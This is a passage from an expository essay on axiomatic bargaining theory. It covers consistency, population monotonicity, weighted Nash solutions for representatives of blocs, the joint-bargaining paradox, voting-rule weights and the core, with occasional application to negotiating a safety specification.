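The theory assumes that if the renewed talks fail, the parties who reopened their part fall back to the original disagreement point, as if their old terms had lapsed. If the old terms instead stay in force until everyone involved agrees to replace them, a Pareto optimal agreement is safe under any rule that leaves nobody below their fallback, because any change that helped one party would hurt another. Consistency is therefore most valuable for agreements that expire or that a party can suspend.

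A more basic objection is that institutions divide their work by subject, not by fixing other people's utilities. They give one committee medical rules and another transport rules, and the same people may have interests in both. Suppose two parties must divide one unit in each of two areas. Party 1 values the first unit at 3 and the second at 1, while party 2 values them the other way round. If separate committees apply the Nash solution, they split both units equally and each party gains 2. If the parties bargain over both areas together, each takes the unit it values more and gains 3. Consistency does not prevent this loss, because it concerns dividing up the parties, not the subjects.

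Splitting the talks into stages can change the final result. In 1977, Kalai proposed a property called step-by-step negotiation, under which the parties can first agree on an outcome from a smaller feasible set, then use it as the disagreement point for the full set, and still reach the same result. The egalitarian solution has this property because it adds equal gains at each stage, but the Nash solution lacks it. In the earlier example of a feasible set that grows, the Nash solution gives (1, 0.5) if the parties bargain over the larger set from the start. If they first settle on (0.8, 0.6) in the smaller set, they stay there because that outcome is also on the edge of the larger set. Party 2 would therefore push for an interim agreement, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.6.

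The objection is weaker when the parts are independent. If each committee's decisions affect only its own members, and nobody belongs to two committees, the product of everyone's gains equals the committees' individual products multiplied together. Each committee can then apply the Nash solution without knowing anything about the others. If a shared budget is the only link between the committees, fixing each one's share has the same effect as fixing the outsiders' gains. Thomson (2012), in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, notes that some authors regard consistency as a principle of fairness and others as an operational principle. The objection mainly affects the operational reading, because a division could still be fair in the sense that no subgroup has grounds to appeal it, even if no institution hears such appeals.

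In some negotiations, parties leave with a fixed share. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) discusses a game in which one party proposes how to divide a sum of money and the others accept or reject in turn. Whoever rejects makes the next proposal after a delay. With three or more parties, almost any division can result, because the others can threaten to give nothing to anyone who departs from the expected division.

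Krishna and Serrano changed the game in 1996 so that parties who accept an offer can take their shares and leave while the rest keep bargaining. The bargaining can then shrink to two parties, whose game has only one equilibrium. Working backwards from that equilibrium removes the need for any assumption that rules out such threats. As the delay between offers gets shorter, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

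This reply works for money, which people can take with them. It works less well for a safety specification, because its rules still apply to people who have left the talks, and later changes could affect them.

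## When parties join or leave

Consistency concerns a fixed list of parties, some of whom settle early, but the list can also change. A state may join a treaty after the others have signed, or an authority may realize that its consultation left out a region. The main axiom for such changes is population monotonicity, which requires that no existing party benefits when a new party joins and the opportunities do not grow.

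The axiom applies when the outcomes in which the newcomer gains nothing form exactly the problem the original parties faced before, so the opportunities have not grown. Each original party must then get no more in the new problem than it got in the old one.

The motivating case is the division of a fixed bundle of goods among more people. Thomson's 1985 survey *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population* accepts that newcomers may bring resources, but argues that the fixed case still reveals a lot about the rules. The reason for the axiom is solidarity. According to *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), the newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone's, and meeting them usually requires sacrifices. The axiom prevents some of the original parties from profiting while others make those sacrifices.

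### How a newcomer can help one party

Suppose two parties can reach any gains that sum to at most 2. All the main bargaining solutions give each party 1. A third party then arrives and brings one new option, worth 1.5 to the first party, 0.4 to the second and 1 to the third. The parties can also choose lotteries between this option and the old outcomes, with free disposal. The first two parties could already reach gains of 1.5 and 0.4, which sum to 1.9, so their opportunities have not grown.

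| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 1) | (1.25, 0.667, 0.833) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (1, 1) | (0.976, 0.976, 0.488) |
| Egalitarian | (1, 1) | (0.769, 0.769, 0.769) |
| Leximin | (1, 1) | (1.154, 0.769, 0.769) |

The Nash solution violates the axiom, because party 1's gain rises from 1 to 1.25. Party 3 can gain only through an option that also suits party 1, so party 1 has acquired an ally. The Nash outcome is a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the new option and a 1/6 chance of party 2's favourite, (0, 2, 0), and party 2 bears the whole loss from the change.

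The largest possible gains are 2, 2 and 1, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution each party gets about 48.8% of its largest possible gain. Both original parties lose a little. They also lose equal amounts under the egalitarian solution, but not under leximin, where party 1 keeps any gain that does not reduce what the others get.

### Thomson's two theorems

In 1983 the economist William Thomson proved two theorems about population monotonicity. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that is weakly Pareto optimal, anonymous, scale invariant, continuous and population monotonic. The other theorem replaces scale invariance with independence of irrelevant alternatives and shows that only the egalitarian solution satisfies the resulting axioms. *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian Solution* (1989) states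 this second theorem with symmetry as the equal-treatment requirement.

The egalitarian theorem has a short proof that works by adding parties. It starts with any problem and calls the gain that the egalitarian solution gives each party e. It then adds newcomers until there are N parties, with N large enough that no outcome of the original problem has gains that sum to more than N × e. In the new problem, the N parties can reach any gains that sum to N × e or less. This problem is symmetric, so a symmetric and weakly Pareto optimal rule gives everyone e.

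Next, we shrink the feasible set to the original outcomes, the outcome in which all N parties get e, and whatever lotteries and free disposal add to these. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, everyone still gets e. If the newcomers then leave, the original problem remains, and population monotonicity requires each original party to get at least e. When the egalitarian outcome is Pareto optimal, nobody can get more than e without someone else getting less, so each gets exactly e. Continuity extends this result to the remaining problems.

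Without the independence axiom, the shrinking step fails. Scale invariance allows a different construction, which is easiest to follow for two parties. We can choose units in which each party's largest possible gain is 1, so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same amount, t. We then add a third party and arrange the three in a circle, so that each pair of neighbours faces a copy of the original problem and all three can get t at once. Anonymity and weak Pareto optimality then give each party t. When the third party leaves, the other two must each get at least t. Since (t, t) is Pareto optimal in the two-party problem, neither can get more, so each gets exactly t.

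This construction requires the parties' largest possible gains to be equal. Otherwise, one of the original parties could gain more in a copy that involves party 3 than it could before. This requirement brings the ideal point, which consists of each party's largest possible gain, into the theorem even though the axioms do not mention it.

### The cost in efficiency

The abstract of Thomson's 1983 paper lists Pareto optimality without qualification. For problems in general, this must mean the weak form, because full Pareto optimality, symmetry and population monotonicity can't all hold even when there are only three parties.

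Suppose that no party can gain more than 1, that parties 1 and 2 can gain at most 1.5 between them, and that parties 2 and 3 can gain at most 1 between them. Without party 3, the other two face a symmetric problem and get 0.75 each. Without party 1, parties 2 and 3 get 0.5 each. Population monotonicity therefore limits the three to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5 when they bargain together. But (1, 0.5, 0.5) is feasible, so party 1 could gain more without either of the others gaining less.

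The Nash solution, leximin and the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution all choose (1, 0.5, 0.5), which violates population monotonicity. The newcomer takes part of what party 2 had, which frees something that only party 1 can use. The ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give everyone 0.5 and leave that unused. The economist Duygu Yengin describes population monotonicity as a strong property that often conflicts with efficiency and fairness in other allocation problems too.

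Thomson (1984), in *Truncated Egalitarian solutions*, found that giving up even weak Pareto optimality adds only more wasteful rules. A truncated egalitarian solution sets a cap for each group of parties and gives everyone in the group the largest equal gain or the cap, whichever is smaller. For groups of three or more, these are the only rules that satisfy the egalitarian theorem's other axioms.

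The cap can never rise when a group grows, because the existing parties would then gain from a newcomer's arrival in a problem with plentiful opportunities. It can fall, so the waste tends to be worse in larger groups. With a cap of 10/n, for example, if everyone could gain 1 without conflict, people in a group of a thousand would get 0.01 each, and people in a group of a million would get 0.00001 each.

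Dropping symmetry instead leads to monotone path solutions, as Thomson (1983) calls them in *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path Solutions*. The parties' gains rise together along a fixed path until they reach the edge of the feasible set, and the path can favour some parties. The egalitarian solution is the special case in which the path keeps all gains equal. With more than two parties, the remaining axioms allow essentially only monotone path solutions. *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path solutions* (1989) explains that the purpose of dropping an axiom is to find out how much it restricts the choice of solution. The additional solutions allowed by dropping symmetry are of little use to an arbitrator who wants to treat a million people alike and waste nothing.

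### Why numbers stop counting

Population monotonicity also determines how much influence a lone dissenter has. In the example from the discussion of outliers, one party gains x and everyone else gains 1 − x. With a single opponent, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality give each side 1/2. If more opponents with the same preferences join, the lone party cannot get more than 1/2, because it got 1/2 against one opponent. Nor can any of the opponents, because each would have got 1/2 alone against the lone party. The only weakly Pareto optimal outcomes within these limits have x = 1/2.

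So every symmetric, weakly Pareto optimal and population monotonic rule gives the lone party a half share, however many others there are, just as the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions do. The Nash solution does not, because under it like-minded newcomers strengthen one another's position, which population monotonicity forbids.

Whether this counts against the axiom depends on who the newcomers are. If they are people with an equal claim to influence, it seems odd that their support would not help the side they agree with. The solidarity argument is more convincing when the parties are heirs dividing an estate, since one heir has no obvious right to profit when another is discovered.

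### How much each party is sure to keep

An arbitrator might care more about how much a party can lose when others arrive than about whether anyone gains. *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division* (Thomson and Lensberg, 1983) compares rules on this basis. Suppose m newcomers join n original parties and the opportunities do not grow. A rule's guarantee is the smallest fraction of an original party's earlier gain that the party keeps, across all such problems. Its group guarantee is the smallest average of these fractions over the original parties. A guarantee structure lists the values for every n and m.

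Harless (2017) reports in *Wary of the worst* that among anonymous and weakly Pareto optimal bargaining rules, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the highest individual guarantees and the Nash solution has the highest group guarantees. The difference between these two measures becomes very large as the number of parties grows.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, when m newcomers join, each original party keeps at least 1/(1 + m) of its old gain, or at least half if there is one newcomer. The bound follows from a lottery that gives the old agreement and each newcomer's favourite outcome an equal chance of 1/(1 + m). Every original party expects at least that fraction of its old gain, and every newcomer expects at least that fraction of its largest possible gain.

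The percentage test gives the limits for the Nash solution. Let r be the fraction of its old gain that an original party keeps, with r above 1 if it profits. The new outcome, with the newcomers left out, was already feasible before they came, so the values of r sum to at most n. The old outcome, with nothing for the newcomers, is still feasible, so the values of 1/r sum to at most n + m. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum of

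r + 1/r − 2

over all the original parties is at most m. Each term equals (1 − r)²/r, which is zero if a party's gain does not change and positive if it changes in either direction.

This limits the total disruption that m newcomers can cause, however large the population is. When one newcomer arrives, each original party ends up with between about 0.38 and 2.6 times its original gain. At most two parties can lose half or more of their gain, and at most 90 can lose a tenth or more. The values of 1/r sum to at most n + m, so the average of r is at least n/(n + m).

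The egalitarian solution does not guarantee existing parties any fraction of their earlier gains when someone joins. If the newcomer can gain at most 0.001 from any outcome, everyone's gain falls to 0.001 or less. The table shows the worst-case effect of one newcomer on a population of a million for each measure.

| Rule | Least that one original party keeps | Least that the original parties keep on average |
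|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 50% |
| Nash | about 38% | 99.9999% |
| Egalitarian | no positive minimum | no positive minimum |

The Nash solution's lower individual figure comes from cases in which one party bears nearly all the loss. Suppose a million people each gain 1 under the old agreement, and the newcomer gains only from an option that gives party 1 nothing and each of the other 999,999 about 1.000001. The Nash solution gives this option a probability of about 62%, so party 1 keeps 38% of its gain and nobody else loses anything. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone, including party 1 and the newcomer, about half of their maximum gain. Compared with the Nash solution, this raises party 1's gain by 0.12 and lowers the others' total gain by about 500,000.

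*Bargaining solutions and relative guarantees* (Chun and Thomson, 1989) compares the sacrifices of the original parties with one another. It takes two of them, divides the fraction of its original gain that one keeps by the fraction that the other keeps, and looks for the lowest value this ratio can have. That value is 1 for the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, since both reduce every original party's gain by the same proportion, and lower for the Nash solution. In the three-party example above, the Nash solution leaves party 2 with 67% of its original gain and party 1 with 125%, a ratio of 0.53. A rule can get a perfect score on this measure even if it halves a million people's gains to accommodate one more, so the score is little help in judging how well a rule handles growth.

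All these measures protect the parties who were there first. Harless also considers protecting newcomers in claims problems, a simpler setting where a sum of money, such as the assets of a bankrupt firm, cannot cover everyone's claims. No rule in this setting can guarantee an individual more than 1/(1 + m) of the original award, or a group more than n/(n + m) on average. Harless then applies the same idea to losses, which ensures that the original claimants share in the shortfall when new claims arrive. Among consistent rules, only the Talmud rule achieves the best possible individual guarantees for both awards and losses. It divides small sums as equally as the claims permit and equalizes losses when the sum is large. Harless finds no counterpart for general bargaining, because utilities have no obvious upper reference point from which to measure a loss.

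### Solidarity or consistency

Under consistency, a party that leaves takes its gain with it, and the others divide the rest. Population monotonicity, applied to departures, instead concerns a party that gives up its gain when it leaves, and requires that no remaining party lose as a result. The Nash solution also fails this requirement, because party 1's gain in the three-party example falls from 1.25 to 1 if party 3 withdraws.

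Consistency and population monotonicity lead to different rules when an arbitrator also wants scale invariance and equal treatment. Lensberg's theorem shows that the Nash solution is the only rule that combines scale invariance and equal treatment with consistency and Pareto optimality. Thomson's shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that combines them with population monotonicity, continuity and weak Pareto optimality. Since the two solutions differ, no rule satisfies all of these axioms.

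Consistency and population monotonicity can be partly reconciled if one is willing to compare people's utilities. *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) weakens consistency so that parties who reopen their part of the agreement may all do better, but none may do worse. The egalitarian solution meets this condition because those parties can always keep the equal gains they had. It is the only rule that combines the weaker condition with weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, continuity and population monotonicity. But under this solution, a single newcomer with little to gain can reduce everyone's gains to almost nothing.

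For large populations, the case for consistency is stronger than the case for population monotonicity. The Nash solution violates population monotonicity, but the total losses stay small when few people arrive. If the population grows by 1% between two revisions of a safety specification, the existing parties keep at least 99% of their previous gains on average. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the axiom by spreading losses to people whose sacrifice may help nobody. If 10,000 people join a population of a million, it guarantees the existing parties only 1/10,001 of their previous gains, though gains would fall that low only if all the newcomers made wholly incompatible demands. Under the Nash solution, however, losses can fall heavily on a few people, who might reasonably ask the others for compensation.

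These comparisons apply to a specification only if counting new people leaves the opportunities unchanged. That is plausible when the newcomers were affected all along but were left out of the first version. It is less so when a new party brings something the others need, such as a government whose cooperation makes enforcement possible. Theorists who study games in which players can pool resources therefore reverse the axiom. *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* defines population monotonicity to mean no player is worse off when others enter.

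Dalrymple's random dictator policy creates another difficulty because the disagreement point depends on which parties are included. Adding one party to a group of n reduces each existing party's chance of being the dictator from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). It also improves the fallback of those who agree with the newcomer and worsens it for those who don't. The old problem is no longer a slice of the new one, so neither population monotonicity nor the guarantees apply.

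Treating a specification's current version as the new disagreement point would avoid losses to existing parties, but it can shut newcomers out. In the three-party example, any chance of the new option reduces the original parties' combined gain below 2, so at least one of them would refuse to move from (1, 1). Party 3 would get nothing, although giving it its full gain of 1 would reduce the other two parties' combined gain by only 0.1.

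The choice of rule also affects who would want to admit new parties. Under a population monotonic rule, no existing party benefits from an admission that brings no new opportunities, so a vote among the existing parties would tend to keep newcomers out. Under the Nash solution, existing parties who share a newcomer's interests have a reason to support its admission, but they also have a reason to recruit as many allies as they can.

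## Representatives of groups of different sizes

Millions of people cannot all negotiate in person, so representatives of countries, professions or other blocs would probably bargain for them. Someone then has to decide whether a representative of 60 million people should have more influence than a representative of 10 million.

The weighted Nash solution allows for such differences by raising each party's gain gᵢ to the power of its weight wᵢ before multiplying. Only the ratios between the weights matter. A party's marginal weight is wᵢ/gᵢ instead of 1/gᵢ, so when the parties divide a fixed amount, each gets a share equal to its share of the total weight.

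Suppose three blocs with 60, 30 and 10 million members divide a benefit of 100 million units, and each bloc splits what it gets equally among its members.

| Weights | Bloc totals, in millions | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 0.56 / 1.11 / 3.33 |
| Square root of population | 47.3 / 33.4 / 19.3 | 0.79 / 1.11 / 1.93 |
| Population | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

With equal weights, a member of the smallest bloc gets six times as much as a member of the largest.

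### Weights as head counts

According to Anbarci and Sun, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the weighted solutions in 1972. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977), Kalai explained where the weights could come from. He proved that the weighted solutions for two parties are exactly those that arise from the ordinary Nash solution when the parties are replicated.

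Suppose two parties who gain x and y are replaced by three identical people who each gain x and two who each gain y. The ordinary Nash solution for these five people maximizes the product of their gains, x³y², so it is the same as the weighted Nash solution for the two parties with weights 3/5 and 2/5. Other numbers of copies can give any other rational weights, and irrational weights are limits of these.

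A rule is replication invariant if copying every party the same number of times leaves the outcome unchanged. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and leximin solutions all have this property. Copying everyone k times raises the Nash product to the power k, so the same outcome still maximizes it. The other three solutions depend on each party's largest possible gain or on how the parties' gains compare, and copying everyone equally changes neither.

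When some parties have more copies than others, only the Nash solution moves towards the more numerous side, as in the earlier example of one party against many. Any weights for the other three solutions have to come from outside the problem. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues) describes a weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of this kind. Each party gets a fraction of its largest possible gain, and that fraction is proportional to its weight.

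These copies share a benefit, as people who breathe the same air do. If people must divide the benefit instead, group size matters under every rule. When 100 million people bargain for themselves over 100 million units, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give each person one unit. When three representatives with equal weights bargain for them, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each bloc a third of the units. The egalitarian solution does the same if it compares the blocs' totals, but it gives each person one unit if it compares their averages.

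### The joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose by joining forces, though one might expect them to gain strength. Suppose three equal parties divide one unit, so each gets 1/3. If two of them merge into a single bargainer, the two remaining bargainers are equal and get 1/2 each. The merged pair then have 1/4 each, and the third party has gained what they lost.

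If k of n parties merge, n − k + 1 bargainers remain, and each member of the bloc gets

1/[k(n − k + 1)].

If k of n people merge into one bargainer, each of them gets a share of 1/(k(n − k + 1)). This is less than 1/n unless k is 1 or n, because k(n − k + 1) exceeds n by (k − 1)(n − k). In a population of a million, if half merge into one bargainer, each of them gets about 1/250,000 of what they would have had alone, and everyone else gets almost twice as much as before.

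Chae and Heidhues (2001) accept this result in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*. They treat a bloc as an institutional player whose preferences aggregate those of its members. Their solution is a weighted Nash solution over individuals, in which each member of a bloc of c people has the exponent 1/c, so every bloc has a total weight of 1. According to Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga in *Bargaining and membership*, Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by the "rights to talk" that people give up when they merge. The members' several rights become one, which benefits the outsiders.

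*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) shows which assumption produces the paradox. Chae and Heidhues' solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and two conditions of equal treatment: interchangeable members of the same bloc get the same gain, and blocs dividing a fixed sum get equal totals. The ordinary Nash solution has all these properties except the last, so anyone who rejects the paradox has to reject equal totals for blocs of different sizes.

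Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, lets people keep their right to talk when they join a bloc. A randomly chosen member of each bloc drafts a proposal, which needs the approval of the bloc's other members. A draw then selects one bloc's proposal to put to the other blocs. Each bloc's chance in this draw is proportional to its size, rather than equal as in an earlier version of the model, so each person is equally likely to write the proposal that everyone votes on. When the parties divide a fixed sum and nobody can gain anything unless everyone agrees, each of the n people gets 1/n of it, however they group themselves.

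Vidal-Puga also applies the model to a three-party example in which smaller groups can earn something by themselves. Two of the parties get 1.135 each if they bargain separately. If they merge, they get 1.125 each when blocs have equal chances to propose and 1.167 each when the chances are proportional to size. According to a later paper with the same title (Vidal-Puga 2012), the remedy has limits, but the paradox does disappear for convex games, in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

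In *Bargaining among groups*, Chae and Moulin (2010) derive a family of solutions from consistency and other axioms. In each solution, a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least zero. The table shows how one unit is divided when these bargaining powers are used as weights.

| Approach | Weight of a bloc of k | Each of two who merge, out of three | Each of k who merge, out of n |
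|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and Heidhues | 1 | 1/4 | 1/[k(n − k + 1)] |
| Chae and Moulin, α = 1/2 | √k | about 0.29 | 1/[√k(√k + n − k)] |
| Vidal-Puga | k | 1/3 | 1/n |
| Chae and Moulin, α = 2 | k² | 2/5 | k/(k² + n − k) |

Merging groups makes their members worse off if α is below 1 and better off if α is above 1. It makes no difference only when α = 1, where weight is proportional to population.

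Blocs would also be hard to hold together under a rule with the paradox. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga let members decide whether to stay in their bloc or bargain alone. When p bargainers divide one unit under Chae and Heidhues' solution, a member of a bloc of k gets 1/(pk) by staying and 1/(p + 1) by leaving. Leaving gives a larger share to any member of a bloc of three or more, and to a member of a pair if there is at least one other bargainer. In the three-party example, each member of the pair gets 1/4 if they stay together and 1/3 if they separate.

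The paradox matters less if nobody can leave, as in Bergantiños and colleagues' example of countries, seen as coalitions of local governments, negotiating cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The paradox also depends on every bargainer being needed for any agreement. Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* shows that two cable operators who negotiate with broadcasters in separate markets can increase their bargaining power by merging. Ray and Vohra (2025) extend Nash bargaining to blocs that can leave and act alone.

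### What a representative should maximize

Besides a weight, a representative needs a way to combine the gains of millions of members into a single number. If that number is the geometric mean of the members' gains, and each bloc's weight is its population, then the weighted Nash solution gives the same agreement as if all the members had bargained directly.

Let a bloc have m members, and let G be the geometric mean of their gains. Raising G to the power m gives the product of the members' gains. Multiplying these products across all blocs gives the product of everyone's gains, which is what the ordinary Nash solution maximizes. The representatives therefore choose the outcome that the whole population would have chosen in person. The overall product is the same however people form blocs, whereas Cousins' group weights had a similar property only for subgroups with equal utility.

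If the blocs have equal weights instead, the product of their geometric means gives each member of a bloc of m people the exponent 1/m, which is Chae and Heidhues' solution. So Chae and Heidhues can agree with supporters of population weights on how to aggregate interests within a bloc, and disagree only about how much weight each bloc should have.

A representative might more naturally report the arithmetic mean, such as income per head. This requires comparable units within the bloc, and it hides inequality. Suppose four people must choose between an even agreement, which gives each person 1.1, and an uneven one, which gives two people 2 each and the other two 0.5 each. The products of their gains are about 1.46 and 1, so the Nash rule picks the even agreement.

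Suppose the four people form two blocs of two, with population weights and arithmetic means. If the two people who would get 2 under the uneven agreement are in the same bloc, the blocs' means under that agreement are 2 and 0.5. The weighted product is 2² × 0.5² = 1, and the even agreement still wins. But if each bloc contains one of them, both means are 1.25. The weighted product rises to about 2.44 and the uneven agreement wins, so whoever draws the boundaries between the blocs can decide the result.

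The arithmetic mean also weakens the protection that the disagreement point gives to individuals. A treaty can raise a country's average while leaving a tenth of its people worse off than with no treaty. A bargain among individuals would rule that out, but a representative who looks only at the average would sign it. Yoo and Sethi (2024), in *Group Bargaining*, model two countries whose treaty creates winners and losers at home, and examine how a group's internal bargaining procedure affects both its power abroad and the inequality among its members.

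In a bloc of 60 million, every proposal is likely to leave at least one member with no gain, which makes the geometric mean of the members' gains zero for every outcome. The representative then needs one of the remedies for zero gains, and different representatives might choose different ones. They would also have to estimate the mean, and errors in a large bloc's estimate carry a large weight.

The result also assumes that the representatives agree on how each bloc's benefits reach its members. If a government can keep the benefits for its supporters after signing, its population weight includes people who receive nothing.

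### Weights from a voting rule

Many committees have a voting rule that gives some members more votes than others. In *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory*, Laruelle and Valenciano ask what such a committee will agree on if it seeks consensus but a coalition with enough votes could enforce an agreement. They keep Nash's axioms and add that a member whose vote never matters gains nothing. The outcome must then be a weighted Nash solution whose weights depend on the voting rule.

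These axioms allow many ways to calculate the weights. One more axiom, about how the outcome changes when a coalition loses its power to decide, leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index. If members join a coalition one at a time in random order, a member's index is the probability that the coalition first has enough votes when that member joins. If the rule requires unanimity, everyone has the same index and the result is the ordinary Nash solution.

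Suppose the three blocs have 60, 30 and 10 votes, in proportion to population, and divide the same 100 million units.

| Votes needed | Weights of the three blocs | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.67 / 0 / 0 |
| 67 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.11 / 0.56 / 1.67 |
| 75 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.83 / 1.67 / 0 |
| 91 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.56 / 1.11 / 3.33 |

Allocating votes in proportion to population does not make bargaining weights proportional to population. If 67 votes are needed, the blocs of 30 and 10 million have equal weight, because either can reach 67 with the largest bloc but they cannot reach it together. If 75 are needed, the smallest bloc's votes never affect the outcome.

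Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees*, explain the weights as members' chances of making a proposal. In their model, a randomly drawn member makes a proposal, which every member must accept. If anyone refuses, the talks either fail for good, with a small probability, or continue with a new draw. As that probability approaches zero, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution, with each member's weight equal to its probability of being the proposer.

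The voting rule affects the draw because a proposer needs the support of a coalition that could win a vote. If members join in random order and the one who completes a winning coalition makes the proposal, the weights are the Shapley–Shubik index. Another procedure in the paper gives the normalized Banzhaf index, which is based on the number of winning coalitions that would lose without a given member. With 67 votes needed, this changes the weights from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The weights therefore depend on both the voting rule and how the committee chooses the proposer.

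Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, use the Nash solution to define a "neutral" voting rule for representatives of groups of different sizes. Reproducing a bargain among all 100 million people would require weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. No three-member voting rule gives those weights under the Shapley–Shubik index, because the four patterns in the table, with the blocs in any order, are the only ones possible. Larger committees have more possible patterns. A committee of any size could also set the weights directly by choosing the proposer at random, with probabilities proportional to population.

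### Counting people or counting institutions

Supporters of population weights and supporters of equal weights both appeal to equal treatment, but they disagree about who the parties are. Symmetry requires equal weights if the parties are institutions, but population weights if they are people, because representatives are then only a means of reaching the agreement that the people would have made themselves.

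Equal weights make the result depend on how people are organized. In the first example, the bloc of 60 million gets a third of the benefit. If it splits into six blocs of 10 million, there are eight equally weighted blocs, and its people get three quarters. Population weights remove any reason to split or merge to gain influence.

The case for equal weights is strongest when institutions have rights of their own. A state of 10,000 people may have the same legal right to refuse a treaty as a state of 1.4 billion. Population weights would also protect the small state very little. Under the weighted Nash solution, if the weights sum to 1, a party with weight w gets at least a fraction w of its largest possible gain. Equal weights among 200 states therefore guarantee each state 0.5% of that gain, while population weights in a world of 8 billion guarantee the small state only about one part in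 800,000. But equal weights give each citizen of the small state 140,000 times the weight of a citizen of the largest state.

Actual institutions often compromise between equal weights and weights proportional to population. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* calculates that countries' voting weights under the European Union's Treaty of Nice grew roughly as population to the power 0.48, close to the square root. One argument for square-root weights in ordinary voting is that if people's opinions are independent, one person's chance of changing their representative's position is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the bloc's size. If people within each bloc tend to agree, the argument favours weights more nearly proportional to population. This argument has little force for a representative who maximizes the geometric mean of members' gains, because every member then always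 affects the representative's position, not only when opinion is evenly split.

Another reason to favour small groups is that they might otherwise choose not to cooperate. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* finds that efficient voting weights are proportional to each group's stakes, but that groups with little incentive to take part may need more. When groups differ only in population, this argument supports a minimum level of representation for the smaller ones. It applies less directly to bargaining, where no party can end up below its disagreement payoff and any positive weight gives it some gain. A small group would need extra weight only if that gain were too small to make taking part worthwhile, or if the group could get more elsewhere than its disagreement payoff.

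Population weights are better justified for a safety specification that affects people individually, but they require a clear list of who belongs to which bloc. Kolly and Segerie mention stakeholders including countries, religions and companies, and one person can belong to all three. If each bloc is weighted by its number of members and its representative maximizes the geometric mean of their gains, that person's gain has an exponent of 3 in the overall product, while the gain of someone with no religion or employer has an exponent of 1. People would count equally if each person divided one unit of weight among their blocs and each representative weighted members' gains by the amounts they had assigned to that bloc.

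## Coalitions that can act on their own

Most of the blocs discussed so far could refuse an agreement but could not carry out one of their own. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes a pure bargaining problem as one in which only the full group can get more than its members would get separately. This assumption fits a budget negotiation in which every country has a veto, but not a treaty negotiation in which some of the states could sign a smaller treaty among themselves.

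A group of n parties can form 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions smaller than the whole group, counting single parties. That is 6 for three parties, 1,048,574 for 20, and a number with about 301,000 digits for a million. Any of these coalitions may be able to act on its own, but the feasible set and the disagreement point do not include what those with two or more members could do by themselves. A rule that uses only these two inputs can therefore choose an outcome that some coalition would rather abandon.

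### The core

A coalition blocks an outcome if it could act alone and make all its members better off. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks.

Suppose three parties can divide one unit of money, and each gets nothing alone. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each party 1/3. Now suppose parties 1 and 2 can secure 0.8 without party 3, and no other pair can secure anything. The equal split gives parties 1 and 2 only 0.667 between them, so they block it. The core consists of all divisions that give these two at least 0.8 in total. One such division gives party 1 everything, which illustrates Serrano's point that the core is not a theory of fairness.

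In the three-pair example, every pair could secure 0.8, so each pair must get at least that much to stay. Adding up the three requirements counts each party twice, so the parties would need a total of at least 1.2. They have only 1, so the core is empty. If parties 1 and 2 leave the equal split and take 0.4 each, party 3 can offer 0.5 to party 1 and keep 0.3. Party 2 can then offer 0.4 to party 3 and keep 0.4, and so on without end.

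Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that this kind of calculation can always test whether the core is empty when payoffs are transferable, as money is. In the test, each party divides its time among coalitions, and each coalition produces in proportion to the time its members spend together. The core is empty exactly when some division of time produces more than the full group can. In the three-pair example, each pair works together half the time, which produces 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

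### Threats as constraints

Two simple adjustments to the Nash solution account for the pair's option in the one-pair example. The first treats the option as a constraint and maximizes the product of the gains within the core, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Compte and Jehiel use this definition in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (2010). The second sets the disagreement payoff of each of parties 1 and 2 to 0.4. The three parties then divide the remaining 0.2 equally, which gives about (0.467, 0.467, 0.067). Party 3 therefore gets a third of what it gets under the first method.

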